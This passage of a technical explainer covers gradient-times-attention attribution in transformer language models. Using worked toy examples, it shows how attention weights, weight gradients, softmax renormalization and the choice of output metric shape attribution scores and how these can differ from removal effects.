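# Gradient Times Attention: What Large and Small Gradients Say About a Model's Output

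## Attention weights, gradients and attribution scores

Gradient times attention estimates how much one attention link inside a transformer contributed to one of the model's outputs. Transformers are the neural networks behind large language models, and attention is the part that moves information from one place in a text to another. The method multiplies an attention weight, which measures how strongly the model reads from a position in the text, by a gradient, which measures how the output would change if that weight changed slightly. It is one of many attribution methods, which divide an output among the inputs or internal parts that produced it.

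A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream because each layer adds its result to what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. For example, a competent model gives "Rome" a high logit after "The Colosseum is in" (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

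Most layers contain an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention carries information between positions, and a position can read from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026, *PatchLens*). The model makes its prediction at the word "in". If it predicts "Rome" there because of the Colosseum, some attention head must have carried information about the Colosseum forward.

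### One attention head, step by step

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. Take one head as it works at the position of "in", and treat each word as a single token. (Real tokenizers are less tidy: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft and colleagues.)

The head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get a query vector q for the reading position i, and a key vector k and a value vector V for every source position j. It compares the query with each key by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The result, divided by the square root of the key's length d, is the attention score:

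a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores are 1.79 for "The", 2.48 for "Colosseum", and 0 for both "is" and "in". A function called the softmax then turns scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

s_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_k exp(a_ik)

The exponentials are about 6, 12, 1 and 1, which add up to 20, so the weights are 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05. Weights are never negative, and for each reading position they sum to 1.

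A score depends only on the two positions it compares, but changing one score changes every weight in its row. If the score for "The" fell to 0, the weight on "Colosseum" would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the score for "Colosseum" stayed the same.

Next the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Another learned matrix maps this sum to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at the position of "in". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the heads of a layer are independent and additive, so each head's output is a separate term in a sum. It also stresses that queries and keys determine where a head reads, while value vectors and the output matrix separately determine what it copies. A connection is one link in one head, from a source position j to a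 reading position i.

The value vectors in this example have two entries, although those in real heads often have 64 or 128. A larger first entry raises the score of "Rome" relative to "Paris", and the second entry has an unrelated effect. If the value vectors are (0.1, 0.2) for "The", (4, 1) for "Colosseum", (−2, 2) for "is" and (2, 4) for "in", their weighted sum is (2.43, 0.96).

Attribution also needs a single number to explain, the output z. Researchers use a logit, a probability, or a logit difference. Here, z is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a single logit has no absolute scale, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking a difference cancels any such shift and narrows the question to why the model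 prefers one answer to another. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the toy model passes the first entry through unchanged, so z = 2.43.

### Gradients and backpropagation

A gradient is the change in an output divided by a very small change in a quantity it depends on. If the attention weight on "Colosseum" rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and the other three weights stay fixed, the logit difference rises by 0.04, so the weight gradient g of that connection is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. The connection to "is" has a weight gradient of −2, because a larger weight on "is" would push the model toward "Paris".

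The softmax could never produce this change, because the four weights would then sum to 1.01. The weight gradient describes a hypothetical adjustment to one weight after the softmax.

In the toy model the gradient is 4 whatever the weight, because the output changes linearly with the weight. The simplest real case is similar. Elhage and colleagues show that in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits are a linear function of the tokens when the attention weights are frozen. Models in ordinary use have many layers, and later softmaxes, MLPs and normalization steps make the output nonlinear, so the gradient is accurate only close to the values the model computed.

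Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the attention weights in one backward pass. Estimating them by nudging each weight and running the model again would take about 512 million runs for a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, since each head has about 500,000 connections. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule. If A changes B at a rate of 4, and B changes C at a rate of 0.5, then A changes C at a rate of 2. The algorithm starts at the output and works back through the layers, reusing the rates it has already calculated for later layers.

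Training and attribution compute gradients with the same algorithm. In training, developers take gradients with respect to the model's learned parameters and then adjust those parameters. For attribution, researchers leave the parameters alone and take gradients with respect to the inputs or internal quantities of a single run. Ferrando and colleagues give speed as the key advantage of gradient-based estimates over experiments that replace parts of the model one at a time, where each replacement requires a new run.

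### Reading, sensitivity and contribution

An attribution score is meant to explain a single output, such as why this model preferred "Rome" on this prompt. Researchers use these scores to debug failures, look for biases, and narrow millions of internal quantities down to a few worth close study. A researcher might ask three questions about an attention connection, and the answers differ even in the toy example.

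| Source position | How much the head reads (attention weight) | How sensitive the output is (weight gradient) | How much the reading contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Colosseum | 0.60 | 4 | 2.40 |
| is | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 |
| in | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The attention weight on "The" is six times the weight on "in", yet "in" contributes more. The output is quite sensitive to the weight on "is", but that weight is so small that "is" contributes little. Gradient times attention, the product of the weight and its gradient, is meant to estimate the contributions in the last column. Here the estimates are exact and add up to z, because everything after the softmax is linear.

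The distinction between sensitivity and contribution is older than its use on attention. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) separates local attribution, the response to an infinitesimal change, from global attribution, the effect of a feature measured against a baseline. The paper illustrates this with two investments. The second returns about ten times as much per dollar, so it has the higher local attribution, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor holds a hundred times more of the first, the first still accounts for most of the final sum and has the higher global attribution.

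*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) makes the same distinction for language models, between sensitivity and saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity. Gradient times input, the dot product of an input vector and its gradient, measures saliency, because whether an input mattered also depends on what the input was. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) adds a requirement called completeness, which is that attributions should sum at least approximately to the output. Raw gradients need not satisfy this requirement.

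In real models, there is a large gap between how much attention a token receives and how much it contributes to the output. Many transformers have attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention almost regardless of content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between its large share of attention and its limited contribution. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch in models that process images as well as text. In four of these models, at the layer where sinks were strongest, sink tokens held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, because their value vectors were small. In the Gemma-4 models, however, image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and dominated the attention output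 of their layers. A sink-like attention weight is therefore not enough to determine a token's contribution without also checking its value vector.

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) puts this into a formula. A token's share of an attention layer's output is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is negative when the value vector points against the output. This share only measures a token's contribution to the layer's own output, and a vector that dominates one layer may have little effect on the choice between "Rome" and "Paris". The weight gradient measures how a change in the attention weight affects z itself.

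### Removal, patching and faithfulness

A more direct way to test whether an input or a connection mattered is to delete it and run the model again. The removal effect is the actual change in the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version for inputs, which drops a token from the prompt and subtracts the new probability of the answer from the old one.

Deleting a connection can raise or lower z, depending on whether the deletion happens before or after the softmax. In the example, setting the weight of the connection from "The" to zero after the softmax lowers z from 2.43 to 2.40. Blocking the same connection before the softmax raises z to 3.43, because the other three weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Something related may happen with real sinks. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information, keeping many weakly attended tokens from adding up to a drift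 in meaning.

Deleting an activation (an intermediate vector inside the model) also destroys everything it encodes, which is many facts at once, such as that the sentence is in English and that it asks for a location. Deletion may also push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Activation patching instead replaces an internal quantity with its value from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's procedure, one runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen activation with its saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Patching does not detect parts of the model that handle what the two prompts share, such as the language.

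Neither kind of experiment gives perfectly reliable reference results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and replacement method can change the conclusions. Models also contain backup heads, which take over when a main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment showed only the remaining 30%.

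Researchers still use these experiments to judge whether attribution scores are faithful, meaning how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. For example, a heatmap that highlights "Colosseum" looks right to a human reader whether or not the model used that word. A common test deletes the items that a method ranks highest, which should change the output a lot, and then the items it ranks lowest, which should change it little. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

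Attention weights were the obvious first candidate for an explanation because the model already computes them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the case against them widely known, and several of the objections follow from the mechanism alone. A weight is never negative, so it cannot show that a token counted against the answer. It also leaves out the value vector and everything downstream. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note that if the final layer maps a token's value vector to zero, the token has no influence through that vector, however large its weight. In later layers, the vector at "Colosseum" already mixes in information from other words, so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on that word. Quite different sets of weights can also produce nearly the same output, so the output does not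 uniquely identify the attention pattern (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Defenders reply that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes attention weights as still widely used for debugging. The weight gradient is a natural addition because it can be negative and depends on the value vector and on what later layers do with it.

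## What the product of attention and gradient computes

The weight gradient follows from the chain rule. Take a single head at a single reading position, and leave out the index i for now. The head's output o is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

o = Σ_j s_j V_j

The attention weights in this row affect the rest of the model only through o. Let u = dz/do be the gradient of the output z with respect to o, a vector whose entries are the rates at which z changes with each entry of o. The head's output matrix and all the later layers are already part of u. If one weight s_j rises slightly while the others stay fixed, o moves in the direction of V_j, and z changes at the rate

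g_j = u · V_j

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same formula in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, a study of how training shapes attention. They differentiate the training loss, which falls as the right answer becomes more likely, so connections that help the right answer have negative gradients in their paper and positive ones here.

Every source position in a row shares the same u, so any difference between the weight gradients in a row comes from the value vectors. In the toy model with the Colosseum, u is (1, 0), so the value vector (4, 1) has a weight gradient of 4. If later layers also used the second entry at a rate of −0.5, u would be (1, −0.5) and the weight gradient would be 3.5, even though nothing inside the head had changed.

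Multiplying by the attention weight gives gradient times attention:

s_j g_j = u · (s_j V_j)

The vector s_j V_j is the part of the head's output that comes from position j. Gradient times attention is the dot product of this vector with u, so it is gradient times input with s_j V_j as the input.

The product s_j g_j is also a first-order estimate of how much z would fall if the weight s_j were set to zero. This would change the weight by −s_j, and at a rate of g_j that changes z by −s_j g_j. "First-order" means the estimate assumes that the rate stays the same all the way down to zero. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calls the method attention attribution and describes it as a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero. It needs only one prompt, so it is easy to apply to any text where a head does something interesting. The drawback, Nanda notes, is that without a second prompt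 for comparison, the score also includes connections that help the model predict that a name comes next, as well as those that determine which name.

Adding the products along a row gives the dot product of u with the whole head output, which is gradient times input for the head at that position. Call this sum m:

m = Σ_k s_k g_k = u · o

Since the weights sum to 1, m is also the attention-weighted average of the weight gradients in the row.

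In a fully linear model, the products of attention and gradient in each layer sum exactly to the model's output. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) shows this with a toy model that has three attention layers, residual connections and nothing nonlinear after the attention weights. Each residual connection is counted as an extra weight of 1 from a position to itself. The products in each layer summed to 0.0955, which was the model's output. Since each layer accounts for the whole output, adding up the scores of all three would count it three times.

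### Large and small weights and gradients

Suppose a model is given "Unlike the Louvre, the Colosseum is in", z is again the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and z is a linear function of one head's output alone. At the final "in", this head has an attention weight of 0.7 on "Unlike", 0.2 on "Colosseum" and 0.1 on "Louvre", and practically none on the other words. The gradients of z with respect to these three attention weights are 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0. (The numbers are invented.) Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.07, 0.40 and −0.30, which sum to z = 0.17.

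"Unlike" has a high weight and a small gradient. The weight gradient is a dot product, so it can be small because the value vector is short, because the value vector points in a direction that does not affect z, or because u is short. Attention sinks often have short value vectors. When u is short, every weight gradient in the row tends to be small, so a small gradient at one source is hard to interpret without the rest of the row. A short u may mean that later layers do not use the head on this prompt. It may also result from saturation, a flat region of a function where the gradient is near zero although a large change would matter. In the example, the other two gradients are large, so the small one must come from the value vector at "Unlike". Nanda reports that connections with a high weight and a low gradient are common in heads that attend heavily to irrelevant tokens, and that the product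 filters them out.

A connection can have a low weight and a large gradient because g_j depends on what the value vector contains, whether or not the head attends to it. For example, a connection with a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 20 has a product of only 0.02. The head gives almost no weight to a source that would strongly favor "Rome" if attended to. The gradient then describes an attention pattern the model didn't use. Because the gradient is a local rate, it can't reliably predict the effect of a change as large as raising the weight to 0.5 in a real model. The connection to "Louvre" is a milder case. It has the lowest weight of the three, but its gradient is large enough to make it the second-largest contributor by absolute value.

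When the attention weight and its gradient are both large, the connection is a strong candidate for having shaped the output. But the first-order estimate also extrapolates furthest for these connections. Reducing a weight from 0.7 to 0 is a much bigger step than reducing it from 0.02 to 0, so the gradient can change more along the way.

When the attention weight and the gradient are both small, the estimated effect of the connection is small. The source may still matter through another head or layer, and many small products can add up. For example, 500 connections with a product of 0.002 together contribute as much as one connection with a product of 1.

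A negative gradient means that reading more from the source would lower z. The product takes its sign from the gradient, which depends on how the researcher defined z. The product for the connection to "Louvre" is negative when z is "Rome minus Paris" and would be positive if the researcher reversed the subtraction. A negative sign doesn't mean that the model made a mistake, since "Louvre" is real evidence for "Paris" and other parts of the model have to outweigh it.

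### What changes when the weights must sum to 1

The weight gradient holds the other weights fixed, which the softmax never does. The attention score a_j comes before the softmax, so its gradient includes the competition between sources. Raising a_j slightly raises s_j at a rate of s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at a rate of s_j s_k. Multiplying each rate by the matching weight gradient and adding up gives

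dz/da_j = s_j (1 − s_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k g_k = s_j (g_j − m)

The sign of the score gradient depends on whether a source is better or worse than the head's current attention-weighted average. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the same quantity as s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k), a weighted comparison with every other source, which is near zero when the sources carry the same information. Agarwal and colleagues point out that gradient descent raises the scores of sources that are more helpful than average and lowers the rest. Because of the factor s_j, the score of a source that the head barely attends to changes slowly, however helpful the source might be.

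Blocking a connection before the softmax is a large change rather than a small one, but its effect on the weights is easy to work out. The weight s_j drops to zero and each remaining weight becomes s_k / (1 − s_j). If z is linear in the head's output, its new value is (m − s_j g_j)/(1 − s_j) plus whatever the rest of the model contributes. Subtracting this from the old value gives the loss:

loss from removal with renormalization = s_j (g_j − m) / (1 − s_j)

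This is the score gradient divided by 1 − s_j. It treats the softmax exactly, but in a real model it is a first-order estimate because the later layers are nonlinear.

| Source | Weight | Weight gradient | Product | Score gradient | z if only this weight becomes 0 | z if the others also renormalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.049 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Colosseum | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.366 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
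| Louvre | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | −0.317 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The two kinds of removal change z in the same direction for "Colosseum" and "Louvre" but in opposite directions for "Unlike". The product for "Unlike" is positive, so deleting its contribution lowers z from 0.17 to 0.10. Blocking the connection before the softmax instead raises z to 0.33, because the weight moves to "Colosseum" and "Louvre", which together contribute more toward "Rome" per unit of attention than "Unlike" does. The two effects have opposite signs whenever a weight gradient lies between zero and m. This is also why blocking "The" raised the logit difference in the earlier Colosseum example, even though "The" contributed slightly to it.

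The divisor matters most for dominant connections. At a weight of 0.95, the divisor is 0.05, which makes the score gradient 20 times larger. Removing the connection also gives all of the head's attention to sources that previously shared 5% of it. A large effect may then be due more to those sources than to the one the researcher removed.

The product also depends on where the value vectors are centered, but the score gradient does not. Suppose all the value vectors in the example share a component that adds 1 to every weight gradient. Because the weights sum to 1, this component adds 1 to z whatever the attention pattern. The products become 0.77, 0.60 and −0.20, so "Unlike" moves from the smallest contribution to the largest, while the score gradients remain −0.049, 0.366 and −0.317. Nanda raises a related concern that a model may rely on the constant part of a head's output, and that changing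 a single attention weight directly disturbs this part. Nanda suggests renormalizing after the change, or first removing the constant bias in the value vectors or even their average over a lot of text.

The product is the better score for measuring how much the information copied from "Unlike" added to z, while the score gradient is better for judging whether attending to "Unlike" rather than elsewhere helped "Rome".

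### From connections to tokens

One source position usually has many readers. Bringing back the index i, Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to a value vector is the weighted sum of the gradients at all the positions that read it, dz/dV_j = Σ_i s_ij u_i. Taking the dot product with V_j gives

V_j · dz/dV_j = Σ_i s_ij (u_i · V_j) = Σ_i s_ij g_ij

Adding up gradient times attention over all the positions that read a value vector gives gradient times input for that vector. Suppose two positions read the value vector (4, 1), with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the gradients of z at those positions are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The weight gradients are 4 and −1, and the products 2.4 and −0.2 add up to 2.2. The gradient for the value vector, dz/dV, is (0.5, 0.2), and its dot product with (4, 1) is also 2.2. Adding a score for the attention weights to a score for the value vectors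 would therefore count the same contribution twice.

Ordinary gradient times input starts from the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer. An embedding affects an attention layer through its value, key and query vectors, and the key and query help determine where heads attend. Gradient times attention leaves out the key and query paths of the head it scores. For a given position, ignoring bias terms, the key path adds a_ij · dz/da_ij for every position that attends to it, and the query path adds the same quantity for every position it attends to.

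These paths can carry information that the value path misses. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a passage mentions William Shakespeare, a playwright, and William Walton, a composer, and the question asks for the author of a play. The names are the candidate answers, and the words "the author of the play" specify which to choose. If those words act mainly by directing a head's attention to one name, gradient times attention for that head credits the name. The words themselves get credit only through the query path or through connections in earlier heads.

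For a model with one attention layer, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau worked out the whole gradient. Their model classifies a text as positive or negative. It averages several heads, all of which read from the position of a special classification token, and it has no MLP or residual connections. For each head, the gradient with respect to a token's embedding has a value term and a key term. Multiplied by the embedding, and in the notation used here, the result is

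s_t g_t + a_t s_t (g_t − m)

averaged over heads. The value term is gradient times attention. The key term is the attention score times its gradient, and it disappears when the token's value vector is close to the average of what the head reads. Both terms are proportional to the attention weight, which Lopardo and colleagues offer as a partial explanation of why gradients and attention weights often correlate. They add that the correlation need not hold in deeper models.

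Lopardo and colleagues made the same calculation for LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the results. For long texts made of distinct words, a word's LIME score is approximately 1.5 times the difference between s_t g_t and the same product for the placeholder, again averaged over heads. The formula closely matched LIME's output on a 99-token movie review. In this model, gradient times attention and LIME therefore mostly measure the same thing, except that LIME compares the word with a placeholder instead of with nothing. It is unclear how far this carries over to large models, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could accumulate over many layers.

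### Treating attention weights as constants

The key and query paths can keep gradient-times-input scores from summing to the output. In the Louvre example, attention scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 would produce the three weights. The key path then adds −0.10 to "Unlike", 0.25 to "Colosseum" and nothing to "Louvre", and the query path adds 0.16 to the reading position. Gradient times input now totals 0.49, while z is 0.17.

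*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves the general result. If the scores and the inputs both average to zero, the surplus is twice their covariance, measured along the gradient. The surplus is positive when a head gives its highest scores to the sources that help the answer most. Such a head therefore receives too much credit, and others may receive too little.

Edin and colleagues trace the surplus to double counting and give a smaller example. An input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, which multiply to 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the product once through the query and once through the key. Their correction divides the gradient by two at each such multiplication.

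Ali and colleagues instead treat the attention weights as constants when they compute gradients, which in code means detaching them. This leaves only the value path, so for a single attention layer, gradient times input reduces exactly to gradient times attention summed over readers. In a deeper model, the two still differ. Plain gradient times attention ignores the queries and keys of the head it scores, but its gradient u includes the effect of that head's output on which positions later heads attend to. Detaching the weights in every layer removes that effect too, so an early head whose only role is to direct a later head's attention would score zero.

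Normalization causes a more severe problem. Most transformers repeatedly apply LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the whole vector barely changes the result, so gradient times input sums to nearly zero over the vector. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction that remains is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The heads, MLPs and embedding all add vectors to the residual stream, and at the last normalization before the logits, the scores of these vectors nearly cancel, whatever the size of z. This is a good reason to read a product as an estimated effect rather than a share of the output. Ali and colleagues fix the problem by treating the divisor as a constant too.

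They tested both changes on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, they began with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The results below are the areas under the curve of that probability, where higher is better.

| Scoring method | SST-2 (movie reviews) | IMDB (movie reviews) | Emotion in tweets |
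|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.542 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Constant normalization | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Making both changes gave the best results in all three columns, but nearly all of the improvement came from the change to normalization. Holding only the attention weights constant helped slightly on two of these datasets and hurt slightly on IMDB. This is fairly weak evidence that the key and query paths can be ignored, and Edin and colleagues object that doing so may lose crucial information.

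A later comparison suggests that how well it works to treat attention weights as constant depends on the model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, had models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and checked how highly each method ranked the verb's subject. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the subject first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. With constant attention weights, the score was 0.706 on GPT2-small but only 0.533 on Llama-3.2-1B. AttnLRP, which splits the credit for each multiplication equally and follows the key and query paths, scored 0.634 on GPT2-small and 0.814 on Llama-3.2-1B. Plain gradient times input did about as well as random scores on GPT2-small and only somewhat better than random on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model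 families. Their test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form used the subject to do so, which is likely but not certain.

Liang and colleagues keep all the paths and correct the arithmetic instead. Masking a token in the prompt can change both an attention weight and a value vector. Suppose the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the relevant entry of the value vector falls from 4 to 1. The contribution then drops from 2.4 to 0.2, a loss of 2.2. Gradients from the original run predict a loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the weight and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the value, or 3.4 in total. Liang and colleagues use the averages of the two runs, 2.5 for the value and 0.4 for the weight, which give the correct loss of 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. This requires a second run of the model on the masked prompt, and the scores explain only the difference between those two runs.

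### Choosing the output

Every gradient so far depends on z, which researchers can choose in several ways. Suppose two connections affect only the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". The "city" connection raises both logits, with a weight gradient of 3 for each. The "landmark" connection raises the logit of "Rome" and lowers that of "Paris", with weight gradients of 1 and −1.

The city connection has the larger gradient if z is the logit of "Rome", but its gradient is zero if z is the logit difference. Differentiation is linear, so the weight gradient of a logit difference is the difference of the two logits' weight gradients, which are equal for the city connection.

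Probabilities behave differently because they come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give a formula that amounts to the following:

gradient of p(Rome) = p(Rome) × (gradient of the Rome logit − average gradient of all logits)

where the average weights each logit by its token's probability. The formula has the same form as the score gradient, s_j(g_j − m), since both are derivatives of a softmax. For the log probability, the factor p(Rome) in front drops out. The table compares a fairly uncertain model, which gives "Rome" 60% and "Paris" 30%, with a confident one, which gives them 98% and 1.5%.

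| Output z | City connection | Landmark connection |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | 3 | 1 |
| Logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris" | 0 | 2 |
| Log probability of "Rome", uncertain model | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability of "Rome", uncertain model | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Log probability of "Rome", confident model | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Probability of "Rome", confident model | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The landmark connection affects the logits in the same way in both models, but its gradient for the log probability is twenty times smaller in the confident one. A small gradient may therefore mean only that the model already gave its answer a high probability. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that a larger change, such as adding 2 to a logit, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

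Probabilities also flatten out near zero. An unlikely answer can hardly become less likely, so a connection that works against it barely changes its probability. For a similar reason, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* warns that measuring probability can miss components with a negative effect. In its experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, probability also made the last token of the subject look more important than the logit difference did.

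Lerma and Lucas nevertheless favor probabilities in general. They argue that the gradient of a single logit doesn't reflect changes in the other logits, which may be rising by the same amount, whereas the probability depends on all of them and connects directly to the loss that training minimized. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an image classification example in which a picture shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. A gradient-based heatmap for the cat's logit also highlights the dog. Explaining the probability instead subtracts the heatmaps of the other classes, which removes the dog. But Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods whose gradients tend to vanish when the model is confident. This exception applies to gradient times attention because it uses the gradient at a single point.

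A logit difference has some of the advantages of both, since it subtracts a rival answer without flattening out at high confidence. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced this approach for gradient-based explanations of language models, where the rival answer is called the "foil". Contrastive gradient times input, as defined in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), multiplies the token embedding by the gradient of the difference between the target's output and the foil's. The corresponding version of gradient times attention multiplies the attention weight by the same kind of gradient.

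The gradient of a logit difference depends on the choice of foil. In the earlier example, "Louvre" has a strongly negative gradient because the foil is "Paris". Its gradient might be close to zero if the foil were "Athens". The difference also does not distinguish raising "Rome" from lowering "Paris", so it can help to compute the two gradients separately before subtracting. Nanda recommends the logit difference when a task has two clear candidate answers, and the logit or log probability of the correct answer when there is no natural foil.

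For longer answers, Liang and colleagues sum the log probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed response, including any written-out reasoning. The gradient of this sum is the sum of the tokens' gradients, so a source that supports one part of the response and opposes another can score near zero. Revealing its influence would require scoring the two parts separately.

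## Why the gradient can differ from the effect of removal

A weight gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a connection's weight, while removing the connection sets that weight to zero. Gradient times attention can therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of removal when the gradient changes between the current weight and zero.

Suppose that the later layers work like a switch for one connection. The output barely responds until the attention weight s gets close to 0.5, then rises steeply, and then levels off:

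z = sigmoid(20(s − 0.5)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The gradient of z with respect to s is 20z(1 − z).

| Attention weight s | Output z | Weight gradient | Gradient times attention | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
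| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.1 | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

Removing the connection at a weight of 0.9 lowers z from about 1 to about 0, but the product of gradient and weight is only 0.006 because the curve is nearly flat there. At a weight of 0.5, the product is 2.5, which is five times the actual drop in z and more than z could ever drop. If connections were ranked by this product, the one at 0.4 would score about 140 times as high as the one at 0.9, although removing it lowers z by only about an eighth as much.

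The gradient is the same at attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9, even though the first connection has not yet reached the switch and the second is well past it. Multiplying by the attention weight helps a little, because it makes the second product nine times the first, but the effects of removing the connections differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) warns that gradients can mislead where the local gradient is zero. Its examples are the sigmoid and tanh functions that act as gates in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Transformers have similar flat regions. For instance, when a later head puts nearly all of its attention on one token, small changes in the scores hardly affect the softmax output.

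### What the error depends on

For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly:

s·g − (z(s) − z(0)) = (s²/2) · z″(t), for some t between 0 and s

The left side is gradient times attention minus the removal effect. On the right, z″ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The product overstates the effect of removal if the curve bends upward all the way from 0 to s, and understates it if the curve bends downward all the way. At the same curvature, the error grows with the square of the weight, so the error for a weight of 0.6 is 900 times the error for a weight of 0.02.

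If everything after the head is linear, the curvature is zero and the estimate is exact. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that in a linear model, the gradient times an input equals the effect of removing that input, and the products for any group of inputs add up to the effect of removing the whole group. The same holds for attention weights as long as the removal leaves the other weights unchanged.

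Gradient times input can differ from the effect of removal even when the model is linear near its current state. Take a unit that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 10, and outputs zero otherwise. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 10.1. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, about a hundredth of that. The function is linear around 10.1, but removal takes the input below 10, where the slope is zero. The threshold comes from a bias term, a constant that the unit adds to its input (here −10). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) criticizes gradient times input for placing misleading importance on such terms. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes these differences back through the network, so it can assign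 credit even where the gradient is zero.

A layer's position probably matters as well. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, found that features closer to the output in image models had a more linear relationship with it, which tended to make attribution errors smaller. By the same reasoning, gradient times attention should usually be more accurate for late heads than for early ones, though even the final head's output passes through the last normalization step, which is nonlinear, before reaching the logits.

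### Integrated gradients

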